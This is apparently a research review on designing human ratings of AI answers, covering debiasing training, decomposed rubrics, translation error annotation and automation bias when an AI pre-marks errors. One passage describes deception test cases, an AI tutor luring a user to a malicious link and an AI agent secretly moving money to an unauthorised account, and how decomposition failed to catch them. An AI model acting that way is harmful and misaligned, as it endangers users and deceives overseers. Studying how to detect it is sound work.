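*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a short online exercise that gives people feedback without a game. They answer three questions that each tend to cause a different error, learn the correct answers and the reasons for their mistakes, and write down what they have learned. The exercise raised scores on a reasoning test. A course for raters could use three flawed AI answers in the same way.

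### Does the effect last and carry over?

Training is most useful if its effect lasts (retention) and carries over to situations unlike the training (transfer). In the first experiment, Morewedge and colleagues found some transfer to new types of question. Eight weeks after playing the game, people still showed less confirmation bias on question types it had not taught, and they did about as well on these as on the types it had taught. But they were still answering a bias questionnaire that they knew was part of the study.

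In a harder test, Sellier and colleagues offered the same game to graduate business students in Paris. The students also solved a business case in a regular class, without knowing that it was connected to the game. Some had played the game up to seven weeks earlier, while others had not yet played it.

In the case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, each student runs a motor-racing team and decides whether to race or withdraw. The story and the potential winnings favour racing. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures and seems inconclusive on its own. A second graph shows the races without a failure. Students who compare the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

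Fewer trained students chose to race (58.8%) than untrained students (72.2%), a difference of 13 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. (The abstract in some copies of the paper gives 29%, which does not match these percentages.) The training changed the decision of about one student in seven or eight, but most trained students still made the wrong choice.

The students had picked their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The trained students scored somewhat higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the game may have caused that. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades, and the effect remained. They also compared only the 94 students who had trained within three days before or after the case, who were probably more alike because they had chosen almost the same dates. The gap between trained and untrained students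 was wider in this group, at 48.0% against 72.7%.

How long the effect lasted is less certain. Among students who had trained 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained six or seven weeks earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but the second group had only 57 people, too few to rule out that the effect had faded substantially.

Withdrawing was also the right answer for every student, so a course that merely made people more cautious would have produced the same result. The trained students were in fact less confident in their decisions. However, the students' written reasons suggest that training made them less one-sided in testing their first idea. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have helped to separate better judgement from greater caution, just as including sound answers in a test set does for raters.

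Training can also help people who are already experts. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave about 40 minutes of training to 56 analysts and 116 master's students. The analysts made up more than half of those who assess national risks in one European country. The training consisted of a short lecture and a group exercise based on the same racing case. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups, on questions about national risks and on general ones, but the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. The researchers retested everyone the same day and had no untrained group, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasts, and some of it may come from practice with the test.

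Whether people thought they were more or less biased than others was unrelated to how biased their answers were. Asking raters whether they need training would therefore be a poor way to decide who gets it.

Korteling and colleagues are more sceptical about training. They found only twelve studies that had tested people at least two weeks after training, and none had waited longer than twelve weeks. Eleven tested games or videos, mostly aimed at the same few biases. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) describes the other study, in which people were taught to recognise the same error in different situations. Four weeks later, a combined score for four statistical errors had improved, but no single bias had fallen reliably.

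Only the racing case met the reviewers' standard for a real test of transfer, which was better behaviour in a different, realistic setting where people did not know they were being measured. The reviewers called the effect marginal, partly because they mistook its 19% for the share of students whose behaviour had changed. Their conclusion still seems fair, since a single study without random assignment is weak evidence that training improves decisions in ordinary life.

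Medicine is a closer comparison in one respect, since a diagnosis, like a rating, can be right or wrong. By April 2022, researchers had published only 17 suitable studies of ways to improve diagnosis by reducing bias. Teaching about biases, teaching strategies against them and giving doctors tools all had mixed results. No study examined decisions in a clinic or followed people over the long term.

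*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two studies of debiasing training with different results. In a randomised trial, mental health professionals who had learned about biases and ways to counter them made fewer errors in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. In another study, medical students who had learned to stop and reason deliberately in error-prone situations made no fewer errors in computer-based cases. The training may have worked in the first study because the cases tested for specific errors of reasoning. Students may also lack the medical knowledge that deliberate reasoning requires.

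### Changing the rater or changing the screen

Fasolo and colleagues distinguish between changing the person who decides, through training, warnings or feedback, and changing the setting, for example by preselecting an option, rearranging the choices or presenting the information more clearly. Of the 100 studies in their review, 32 changed the person, 62 changed the setting and six did both. None compared the two approaches directly, so nobody knows which works better for a given task. Fasolo and colleagues propose conditions under which each should work better.

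| Condition | Favours changing people | Favours changing the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Staff turnover | Low | High |
| Time and attention available | Plenty | Little |
| Decisions | New or complex | Routine and stable |
| Best option | Unknown in advance | Known in advance |

The first three conditions mostly favour changing the setting for online raters, who come and go, often have little time per answer and repeat the same task. A small permanent team of specialists has more to gain from training. But the last condition is a serious obstacle to changing the setting, because designers need raters when they don't already know the right verdict on an answer. Preselecting "flawed" on the form would probably make raters stricter, not more accurate.

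The designer can still present information better without steering raters to a verdict. In one experiment in the review, people judged fund managers' performance more fairly when they could easily see how the whole market had done. An evidence panel similarly puts a relevant fact next to the judgement. In another experiment, recruiters who compared job candidates side by side paid more attention to individual performance and less to gender than recruiters who saw one candidate at a time. Comparing two AI answers may not have the same benefit, because a longer or more confident answer can stand out more beside a plain one.

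Some rating measures fall between training raters and changing the setting. Fasolo and colleagues count a measure as a change of setting only if it takes no extra effort from the person deciding, and a decomposed rubric takes effort. Requiring raters to look for errors changes the form, but it works only if they think harder. The few studies that combined both approaches had mixed results, and in one, training did not have the desired effect when researchers also changed how people made the choice. Designers therefore can't assume that the benefits of two measures add up.

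### How rating differs from these experiments

Korteling and colleagues suspect that debiasing training teaches people a trick for one kind of task without changing how they think in general. This doubt about transfer matters less for rating than for the decisions of a manager or a doctor, because a rater judges hundreds of similar answers. Learning to find and check the claim on which an answer depends may be enough, even if the rater's other decisions don't improve.

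Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. In forecasting, they practise one narrow task and soon find out whether it rained. Raters also practise a narrow task, but they usually get no feedback. Someone who accepts answer A and moves on never learns that pasteurising does not destroy the spores, and after a thousand more answers may only be faster and more confident. The designer has to supply the feedback through test answers with gold labels. However, the evidence in the previous section shows that feedback on every item can make people miss more flaws when flaws are rare.

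Training raters also avoids one of the main objections to debiasing courses. Sellier and colleagues describe the worry that people correct a bias when prompted but forget about it in daily life, where nothing reminds them. A rating screen can show a reminder next to every answer, such as a short question that refers back to a training exercise ("Which claim would do most harm if it were false?").

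Other features of rating make success less likely. Raters do much the same task across very different topics. A habit of checking can carry over from honey to tax law, but the knowledge needed to recognise an error cannot. The debiasing studies mostly used puzzles that people could solve with the information in front of them, like the two graphs in the racing case, so they provide little evidence about raters who lack the relevant facts.

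The twelve studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed also covered mostly different biases from those in the first section. Of that section's seven shortcuts, only anchoring and confirmation bias are among the fourteen biases studied, and the anchoring tests were unreliable. None of the studies trained people to resist fluency, length, confident tone, the halo effect or automation bias, so expecting the average effect of training to hold for these five is extrapolation.

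Participants in the experiments had time set aside for training and usually took the tests soon afterwards. Raters who earn a fixed sum per answer lose money whenever they pause to check something, and may stop checking within days. Also, no study in that review followed people beyond twelve weeks, and many rating projects last longer. In three of the four studies that tried it, playing a training game twice reduced bias more than playing it once. This gives some support for splitting the training time between an initial session and a later refresher, with a new set of test answers before the refresher to measure how much of the first effect remains.

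## Splitting one judgement into separate criteria

Raters can forget their training, but they see the rating form with every answer. One way to change the form is to use a decomposed rubric, which splits one judgement into separate criteria. The idea is older than AI. In *Testing Affirmative Action*, an article about university admissions, Dent and Arkes give the example of Olympic ice skating, which judges once scored separately for presentation and technical merit. Psychologists call such ratings disaggregated, as opposed to holistic.

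### What separate scores can do

When a rater judges answer A in the honey example as a whole, its good parts can hide the bad one. *Comparing Holistic and Atomistic Evaluation of Evidence* (Schweizer, 2012) describes a similar problem in legal trials. According to some psychological models, people who face contradictory evidence build a coherent picture of the case by discounting whatever contradicts it. The alternative is to assess each piece of evidence separately and combine the values by a fixed procedure. A rater who has read three sound paragraphs about coughs already thinks the writer is well informed, and can easily accept the claim that heat destroys the spores. A separate correctness score gives the rater a reason to go back to that claim before reaching a verdict.

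Separate scores also show where raters differ. Suppose one rater gives an answer 9 out of 10 and another gives it 5. The designer cannot tell from these overall scores whether they disagree about facts or taste. With separate scores, the same raters might agree on clarity and tone but give correctness a 5 and a 2, so the designer would know to check the facts. If raters disagree about one criterion on many answers, its wording is probably vague, and the designer can rewrite it or have raters practise on examples with agreed scores.

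However, raters can score each criterion separately and still let their judgement of one affect another. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters marked each type of error individually but still rated off-topic answers as less factual. A rubric lets raters judge each criterion independently, but its designer has to check whether they do.

### Broad dimensions or single claims

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguish analytic rubrics from atomic ones. An analytic rubric scores a few broad dimensions, such as correctness and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into small yes-or-no questions. For the honey question, it might ask:

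- Does the answer say that babies under one should not have honey?
- Does it say that this includes pasteurised honey?
- Does it give botulism as the reason?
- Does it say when a cough needs a doctor?

Atomic items leave less to interpretation. Two raters may disagree about whether answer A deserves a 2 or a 3 for correctness, but hardly about whether it tells the parent to avoid pasteurised honey. Atomic items also give raters knowledge they may lack. A rater who has never heard of heat-resistant spores can still see that answer A fails the second item, but would get no such help from a box labelled "correctness". Atomic items take more work, because someone who knows the right answer has to write new ones for every question, while a designer can reuse broad dimensions for thousands of questions.

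Another option is to split the answer into claims, instead of splitting the judgement into criteria, and have raters check each claim. This can catch errors that nobody foresaw, but raters have to make more decisions. If a rater wrongly flags 2% of true claims and one flagged claim is enough to reject an answer, the rater will reject about 8% of sound answers with four claims and about 22% of those with twelve, assuming the mistakes are independent.

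Scoring an answer by its share of true claims avoids these false rejections but makes a decisive error look small. If answer A makes twelve claims and two are false, it scores 83%. Adding eight true claims about coughs would raise its score to 90% without making the advice any less dangerous.

Yes-or-no items suit facts and explicit requirements, while a scale suits qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity. If correctness is rated on a five-point scale, the form should define each point. Otherwise one rater will give a 2 for a single serious error and another will give a 2 for several trivial ones. A useful definition of 4 is "no error that could change what the reader does", because it gives a clear meaning to any rule that requires at least a 4.

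### The order of the questions

An early judgement can influence later ones even on a form with separate questions. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI judges by having them score either all criteria in one request or each criterion in a separate request. They compared the results with human scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

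On a set of yes-or-no questions about whether answers followed instructions, GPT-4o's agreement with human experts was 0.167 when it answered all the questions together and 0.464 when it answered them separately. The figures for a Llama model were almost the same. Both models strongly favoured "yes" when they answered the questions together. On essays, the difference was smaller, and agreement was sometimes higher with the questions together.

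Human raters cannot start afresh for each criterion, as a model can. A designer can come close by having them score a whole batch of answers for correctness before returning to score clarity, or by assigning the criteria to different people. Both options take more reading time. Putting correctness first on the form adds no reading time, and it lets raters check the facts before they consider tone and structure. This order seems sensible, but the results for AI judges support it only indirectly.

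### Who writes the items

A model can draft a rubric in seconds, while an expert may need much longer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written and human-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of AI answers. The pairs are hard to judge, many because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each pair, two people independently wrote a list of yes-or-no items, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only items on which the two writers agreed. The writers saw the user's instruction but not the answers, so they could not tailor the items to the better answer.

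In a small study, two experienced annotators each judged 100 of the pairs with both kinds of rubric. They chose the better answer 92.0% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini, judging the same pairs, scored 83.0% with the human-written rubrics and 54.0% with its own.

The gap is much too large to be chance. But nobody in the human study judged without a rubric, so the study shows that a good rubric beats a poor one, but not whether either beats a holistic rating. The same annotators also used both rubrics, and Zhang and colleagues do not report which came first, so memory of the pairs may have affected the later judgements.

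The AI judges did have a condition without a rubric. The table gives the range of accuracy across seven models.

| Rubric | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|
| None | 38.8% to 57.3% |
| Written by the judging model | 46.7% to 60.4% |
| Written by people | 73.4% to 85.3% |

Each model did better with its own rubric than with none, by about 2 to 19 points, and much better with a human-written one. People may well benefit too, but probably less on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs of answers that mislead judges who go by appearance.

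Part of the benefit may also come from the knowledge in the rubric items rather than from splitting the judgement. One user asked what 120,000 would come to in savings over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it, so anyone who read that item would know what to look for. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, which favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

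Five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human-written criteria, and more than half of the items each method produced matched no human-written criterion. The method that recovered the most started from general criteria chosen by people. A reasonable compromise is for an expert to list the few points the answer depends on, let a model draft the wording, and then delete whatever the question does not require.

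### Combining the scores

Suppose a rater has read both honey answers carefully, noticed the false claim in answer A, and scored five criteria from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 5 |
| Completeness | 5 | 4 |
| Clarity | 5 | 3 |
| Tone | 5 | 4 |
| Structure | 5 | 3 |
| Mean | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The rater has done the job well, but answer A, which could harm the baby, still has the higher mean score. Correctness is only one of five criteria, so good marks on other criteria outweigh A's error. Other rules for combining the same scores give different results.

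| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 4.4 | 3.8 | A |
| Mean, correctness counts double | 4.0 | 4.0 | Tie |
| Mean, correctness counts triple | 3.7 | 4.1 | B |
| Lowest score | 2 | 3 | B |
| Correctness must reach 4, then the mean | Fails | 3.8 | B |
| Better only if at least equal on every criterion | – | – | Neither |

With a weighted mean, answer B wins only if correctness gets more than a third of the total weight. Even if correctness gets triple weight, polish can still outweigh an error. A correct but clumsy answer that scores 5 for correctness and 2 for everything else would average 3.3 and lose to answer A. Taking the lowest score instead prevents this, but it penalises poor structure as heavily as bad medical advice.

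Huynh and colleagues used the last rule in the table to compare essays because they had no good basis for choosing weights. One essay counted as better only if it scored no lower on any criterion and higher on at least one. The rule is cautious, but it leaves many pairs without a winner, including the honey answers.

For questions where an error can do harm, a minimum score for correctness is the most suitable of these rules. An answer that scores below the minimum is rejected, however polished it is, and the other criteria decide between the answers that pass. But a small scoring mistake can have a large effect, because a rater who wrongly gives answer B a 3 for correctness rejects it. The rule also depends on raters noticing the error. If the halo effect raises answer A's correctness score from 2 to 4, answer A passes with a mean of 4.8.

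The rule should also cover ties and pairs in which both answers fail. Zhang and colleagues describe AI judges that improvised in such cases even with human-written rubrics. One judge found that neither answer named a real NFL quarterback, which the rubric required, and chose the answer that met four of the five items. Another found that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but preferred it for its better explanation. When two answers met every item, a third judge added a criterion to separate them.

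People may do the same if the form asks them to weigh their own scores, so it is safer for raters to enter only the scores and for software to apply the rule. If both answers fail, the software can mark the pair as having no acceptable answer, so that nobody trains a model to prefer one dangerous answer to another.

### Do separate criteria make ratings more accurate?

Splitting a judgement into separate criteria seems to change how answers rank, as well as how precisely they are judged. In the instruction-following data that Huynh and colleagues used, three experts gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and also answered yes-or-no questions about it. The rank correlation (tau) between the two sets of ratings was only 0.534. On three sets of essays it was between 0.59 and 0.68, but there different people had scored partly different criteria.

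Splitting did not reliably bring AI judges closer to people either. On the instruction-following answers, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.536 for overall scores and 0.464 for separate yes-or-no questions. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the combining rule may partly explain the lower agreement, because it counted every "yes" equally, while the experts probably gave some requirements more weight in their overall scores. The study measured only agreement, not accuracy.

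Older research on people's judgements is also mixed. In *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, 115 workers evaluated their own jobs on 13 scales on two occasions. Splitting the judgement and combining the parts by a fixed formula raised agreement between raters. Simple overall judgements did as well on consistency over time and on agreement with supervisors and job analysts. A doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997), concluded that the benefit of "divide and conquer" depends on the measure used. A designer who tests a rubric only by agreement between raters is therefore using the measure on which splitting did better in the job study.

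Opponents of disaggregated ratings have also questioned whether results carry over to new material. The US National Institutes of Health refused to adopt such ratings for research proposals on the grounds that nobody had compared them with holistic ratings on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports two studies designed to make that comparison. The same objection applies to AI answers. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Huynh and colleagues scored people against gold labels both with and without a rubric, the comparison designers most need.

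Raters also have to be willing to use the form. A rater who finds twelve items tedious may tick them all based on one overall impression, which brings back the halo effect. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) studied people's preferences as well as the advantages of disaggregated judgement.

### When the pieces leave out the question

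Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a more radical kind of splitting, in which a model broke up the task itself. They collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long texts, puzzles and deception by AI assistants. About 420 online workers with experience evaluating AI answered them, and so did GPT-5-mini. On 952 test questions, which left out one set that was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time.

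The researchers then tested two kinds of help on the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, and they report results for 122 of these. People without this help could still search the web and consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

In subtask delegation, the first kind of help, the model split each question into an average of about nine subtasks, proposed answers, and flagged the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8. People answered the flagged subtasks, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The table shows how many questions each approach got right, using majority votes.

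| Kind of question | Total | People alone | With subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reading passages | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Facts that need searching | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Extremely hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

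The most striking gain, 25 percentage points on long reading passages, amounts to four questions and only equals the model's own score. People contributed almost nothing to it, because the model passed them just 0.5% of the subtasks for these questions. The gain on factual questions is more interesting, although it amounts to only two more correct answers. Splitting suits these questions because they often chain together several facts that people can look up one at a time, and people handled almost half of the subtasks.

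In the main text, Xu and colleagues report no gain from delegation on deception, but their detailed figures show a loss. Unaided majorities were right on 57%, 17% and 100% of the questions in the three deception sets, while the delegated answers were wrong on every question. Each set contained only four to seven questions, but the researchers' reading of the subtasks explains the failure.

In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model split the judgement into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced fourteen subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Even careful work on these subtasks could not have produced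 the right verdict. A honey rubric that covered only the causes of coughs, the signs that a baby needs a doctor and the layout of the answer would likewise pass answer A.

The method failed on the science questions for another reason. Many required people to consider several constraints together, such as the structure of a molecule and the reactions that could produce it. For some, the model also answered every subtask confidently, passed none to people, and reached the wrong conclusion.

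A rating rubric can avoid these failures because its writer can include the decisive question and raters can see the whole answer while they score each part. Xu and colleagues propose similar fixes for detecting deception, such as subtasks for checking whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal, or a view of the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

In their second kind of help, people answered the whole question after seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions where the model's own answer was right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, though the second difference could easily be chance.

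So people gained mainly by accepting correct suggestions. When the model's suggestion was wrong, they still adopted it 61% of the time. This did not lower their average accuracy on those questions, but they did worse on some individual ones. On 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, the unaided majority was right, but both suggestions were wrong and so was the majority that saw them. The suggestions were most useful with long texts, where people could use them to find the passage to check. On tedious problems, people tended to use them instead of checking.

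Neither kind of help improved accuracy much across the whole set of questions. The best way of choosing between human and model answers raised it from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four questions in 952. The study was far too small to detect such a difference reliably.

### Flaws that no item names

Even a carefully written rubric can omit the flaw that matters. Sadler, an education researcher, argued in a keynote talk that methods with criteria fixed in advance rest on weak theory and often produce unsound judgements. He contrasted these methods with holistic assessment, in which the assessor makes an overall judgement first and then explains it.

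This objection applies to the honey rubric. An answer C could rule out all honey before the first birthday, explain botulism and say when to call a doctor, but then recommend an adult cough syrup for the baby. It would still pass all four atomic items. A rater giving a single overall verdict might well reject it, because the form would not have drawn their attention away from the syrup. Training a model on such rubric scores does not penalise errors that the items leave out.

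A rubric therefore needs an open item, such as "Does the answer contain any other error that could cause harm?", and a "yes" should be enough to fail the answer. The form can require raters to highlight the words they object to, so that they don't treat the item as a formality. Designers can turn recurring complaints into new items.

Splitting can also remove the context that makes a statement misleading. "Honey can soothe a cough" is reasonable advice for an adult, but dangerous for a parent asking about a baby under one. If a rater sees the sentence in a list of claims, without the parent's question, it looks harmless. The screen should keep the question and the full answer visible beside every item.

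Asking raters for an overall verdict after the separate scores can also help, because a conflict between the two may mean that the rubric is missing something. But the verdict shouldn't change the result, because a good impression of an answer could then overrule its low score for correctness. Instead, when the verdict and the scores conflict, a second rater should check whether the rubric missed a flaw or the answer's polish misled the first rater.

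## Requiring raters to look for errors

A rubric directs raters to the flaws that its writer foresaw. Raters have to find any others themselves, and a designer can make that search a required part of the form. There are at least four ways to do this.

| Requirement | What the rater does | Mental step it should force |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the wrong words | Highlights every error, then scores the answer | Checking each statement before forming an overall opinion |
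| Name the strongest objection | Writes the best reason to reject the answer before accepting it | Looking for evidence against a good first impression |
| Write the correction | Types what a rejected statement should have said | Finding out what is true instead of acting on a vague suspicion |
| Meet a quota | Lists a set number of flaws, such as three | Continuing to search after finding one flaw or none |

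A rater who marks errors in answer A has to decide whether to highlight the claim that heat destroys the spores, a decision they could skip if they only gave an overall score. Asking raters to name an objection is a way of telling them to consider the opposite, an instruction psychologists use. To write a correction, raters have to find out what pasteurising does.

Most of the evidence is about error marking, which researchers have developed furthest for machine translation. Beck and colleagues tested required corrections. No comparable experiments have tested named objections or quotas.

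### Three ways to rate a translation

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people rate the output of many translation systems. The simplest method is direct scoring, in which a rater compares a passage with its translation and scores the translation from 0 to 100. This is quick, but raters' scores differ widely. According to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), direct scores also reflect fluency more than faithfulness to the original, which is the shortcut that favours answer A.

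The most detailed method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Trained experts highlight each error, grade its severity and assign it to a category such as terminology or style. The core version has eight categories and 36 subcategories, and the full version has about 200 subcategories, as Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, point out. They argue that so many overlapping categories force raters into arbitrary choices. A formula usually turns the marks into a score:

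score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

If a rater found one major error in answer A and six minor faults of style in answer B, A would score −5 and B −6, so the dangerous answer would rank higher. Some versions of MQM add a "critical" grade, and a designer could fail any answer that contains a critical error. The formula also penalises length, because a text twice as long with equally frequent errors loses twice as many points.

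Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi and colleagues introduced, combines the two methods. The rater works through each passage as follows:

1. Highlight each error in the translation. The rough area is enough.
2. Grade the error as minor (the style, grammar or wording could be better) or major (the meaning has seriously changed, or the text is hard to read or use).
3. If something is missing, highlight a "missing" tag at the end of the text.
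4. Score the whole passage from 0 to 100, with the marked errors still in view.

ESA has no error categories, so raters don't need MQM training. The score comes last so that raters base it on the errors they have just found.

### Does marking errors improve the score?

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 English-to-German translations of the same texts, 12 by machines and one by people. Two groups totalling 18 bilingual speakers and translators used ESA, and ten experienced MQM raters used MQM. The researchers compared the results with earlier MQM ratings by experts at WMT.

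ESA and the new MQM ratings each put 74 of the 78 pairs of translation systems in the same order as the earlier expert ratings. ESA was faster. The typical rater's median time per passage was 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM, which the researchers report as a 32% saving. When they pooled all the ratings, the medians were 29 and 38 seconds, a saving of 23%. Different people used the two methods, so part of the difference may come from the raters. The MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA raters.

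The two ESA groups agreed with each other more closely than the new MQM raters did with the earlier MQM raters (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.28). The comparison is biased towards ESA, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order. Kocmi and colleagues also say that ESA raters were more consistent when they repeated the task two months later, but their figures are mixed. The ordinary correlation between a rater's first and second scores was higher for ESA (0.40 against 0.19), but the rank correlation was lower (0.15 against 0.21).

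ESA, in which raters mark errors before scoring, ranked whole translation systems more accurately than direct scores from WMT, which raters gave without marking errors. On individual passages the difference was small, with a rank correlation with the expert ratings of 0.23 and 0.25 for the two ESA groups and 0.21 for direct scoring. The direct scores also came from a separate project with different raters. Marking errors may therefore help to rank models, but there is little evidence here that it makes a rater's verdict on a single text more accurate.

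The researchers also planted errors by replacing part of some translations with random words. ESA raters highlighted 56% of these errors and MQM raters 76%. Yet ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM raters. Some ESA raters evidently noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking anything, so counting only the highlights would underestimate what they noticed.

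Random words are easy to notice, so a check that uses them mainly tests whether raters are paying attention. A fluent false sentence about spores would be harder to catch.

### Marks depend heavily on who makes them

Raters often disagree about which words are wrong. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation (2026)* found that separate rounds of human marking overlapped with an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 0 means no shared marks and 1 means identical marks. Kocmi and colleagues had MQM raters repeat their own work after two months, and the new marks overlapped with the old ones in only about 29% of cases. A highlight can usefully point to a possible error, but a single rater's highlights make poor gold labels.

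Raters also differ widely in how many errors they mark. With MQM, the new raters marked 0.53 errors per passage, while the earlier experts had marked 3.37 in the same material. Popov and colleagues found a similar gap with ESA when they had people re-rate English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign.

| Raters and method | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
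| WMT raters, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house raters, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The researchers developed RATE, which has fewer error categories than MQM, five severity grades, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. Their in-house raters followed almost the same procedure as the WMT raters but marked about five times as many errors. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter even more than the method. The in-house raters also had extra examples of errors and took more than four times as long, so skill may explain only part of the gap.

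More marks may also mean that raters are stricter, not better at finding errors. The professional translators' scores separated the eight translations into seven statistically distinct groups, while WMT's scores for the same passages separated them into two. This is some evidence that the extra marks carried information, but a bias shared by all the translators could also produce clear differences between the translations.

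*MQM Re-Annotation (2025)* warns that such noise matters more as systems improve, since it can outweigh real differences in quality. One response is to show several translations of the same text side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive ESA* with professional translators on English-to-Japanese texts. With three translations on screen instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100.

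The researchers expected that finding a mistake in one translation would help raters find mistakes in the others. However, the number of marked errors fell from 1.9 to 1.5 per passage, and all ten translations received higher average scores. Raters may have raised fewer false alarms or missed more errors. The study measured agreement and stability, so it could not distinguish between these explanations, which would require planted errors or gold labels. The organisers of WMT (2026) planned to use this side-by-side method to collect that year's human ratings.

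The same study included a smaller comparison in which raters saw one translation on the screen. Clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and more precise score labels raised the number of errors they marked from 2.8 to 3.5 per passage. Raters took about 16 seconds longer, and their scores agreed more closely.

### When an AI marks the errors first

Raters spend much of their time scanning for errors, so an AI could mark likely ones in advance. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 do this for the English-to-German translations that Kocmi and colleagues had used. The AI tended to mark too many errors, because deleting a false mark takes a rater less time than finding a missed error. Professional translators then deleted, changed or added marks and scored each passage themselves.

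When an AI had already marked errors, the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. The drop per error was larger mainly because the average number of marks per passage rose from 0.45 to 1.63, and the AI alone had made 1.51. Average scores also fell from 81.8 to 76.7, so the AI's marks seem to have made raters stricter.

Zouhar and colleagues looked for automation bias in three ways. They first checked whether raters made fewer changes to the AI's marks as the work went on, as people do when they start approving everything. The number of changes stayed steady, which is evidence against growing deference, but raters could still have deferred to the AI from the start.

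They then planted random words that the AI had left unmarked. The table compares raters who saw the AI's marks with the ESA raters who worked without them.

| Check on planted errors | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Rater marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version had more marks than the original | 54% | 61% |
| Damaged version had a lower score than the original | 86% | 76% |

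The reported pass rates, averaged over the three rows, are 65% without the AI and 69% with it. The average hides a ten-point fall in the last row, which matters most when a designer ranks models by score.

Raters kept 84% of the AI's marks in the text just before the AI missed a planted error and 73% in the text just after, so they noticed the failure and became more careful.

Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias was low. The tests show that raters kept reading the text, but random words stand out whether or not an AI has marked them. A harder test would be to plant a fluent mistranslation that the AI had missed.

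When the AI marked no errors in a passage, raters added none in 88% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI misses few errors, but it could also mean that raters simply trusted the AI. The researchers also suggest skipping these passages, which would save up to 24% of the budget and change the order of only one pair of systems. That may be acceptable for ranking translation systems, but with medical answers it would mean that no person checks the passages where the AI missed every error.

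The strongest evidence for the method is that assisted scores matched the independent expert ratings better than unassisted scores did. But both the AI and the raters who saw its marks ranked GPT-4's own translations first. A designer should therefore avoid using a model to mark its own answers.

AI marks also change which verdict takes more work. Raters using a blank form have to add a mark to report an error, but if the AI has already marked one, they only have to leave the mark in place. This may help explain why assisted raters ended up with so many marks.

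### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people checked emissions figures from company reports, shows what happens when one verdict takes more work than the other. Each participant judged ten figures. The researchers varied three features independently, which gave eight conditions:

- Participants who rejected a figure either had to type in the correct one or did not.
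- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants either could earn a bonus for accuracy or could not.

The researchers calculated performance from the other seven figures, four of them wrong and three correct.

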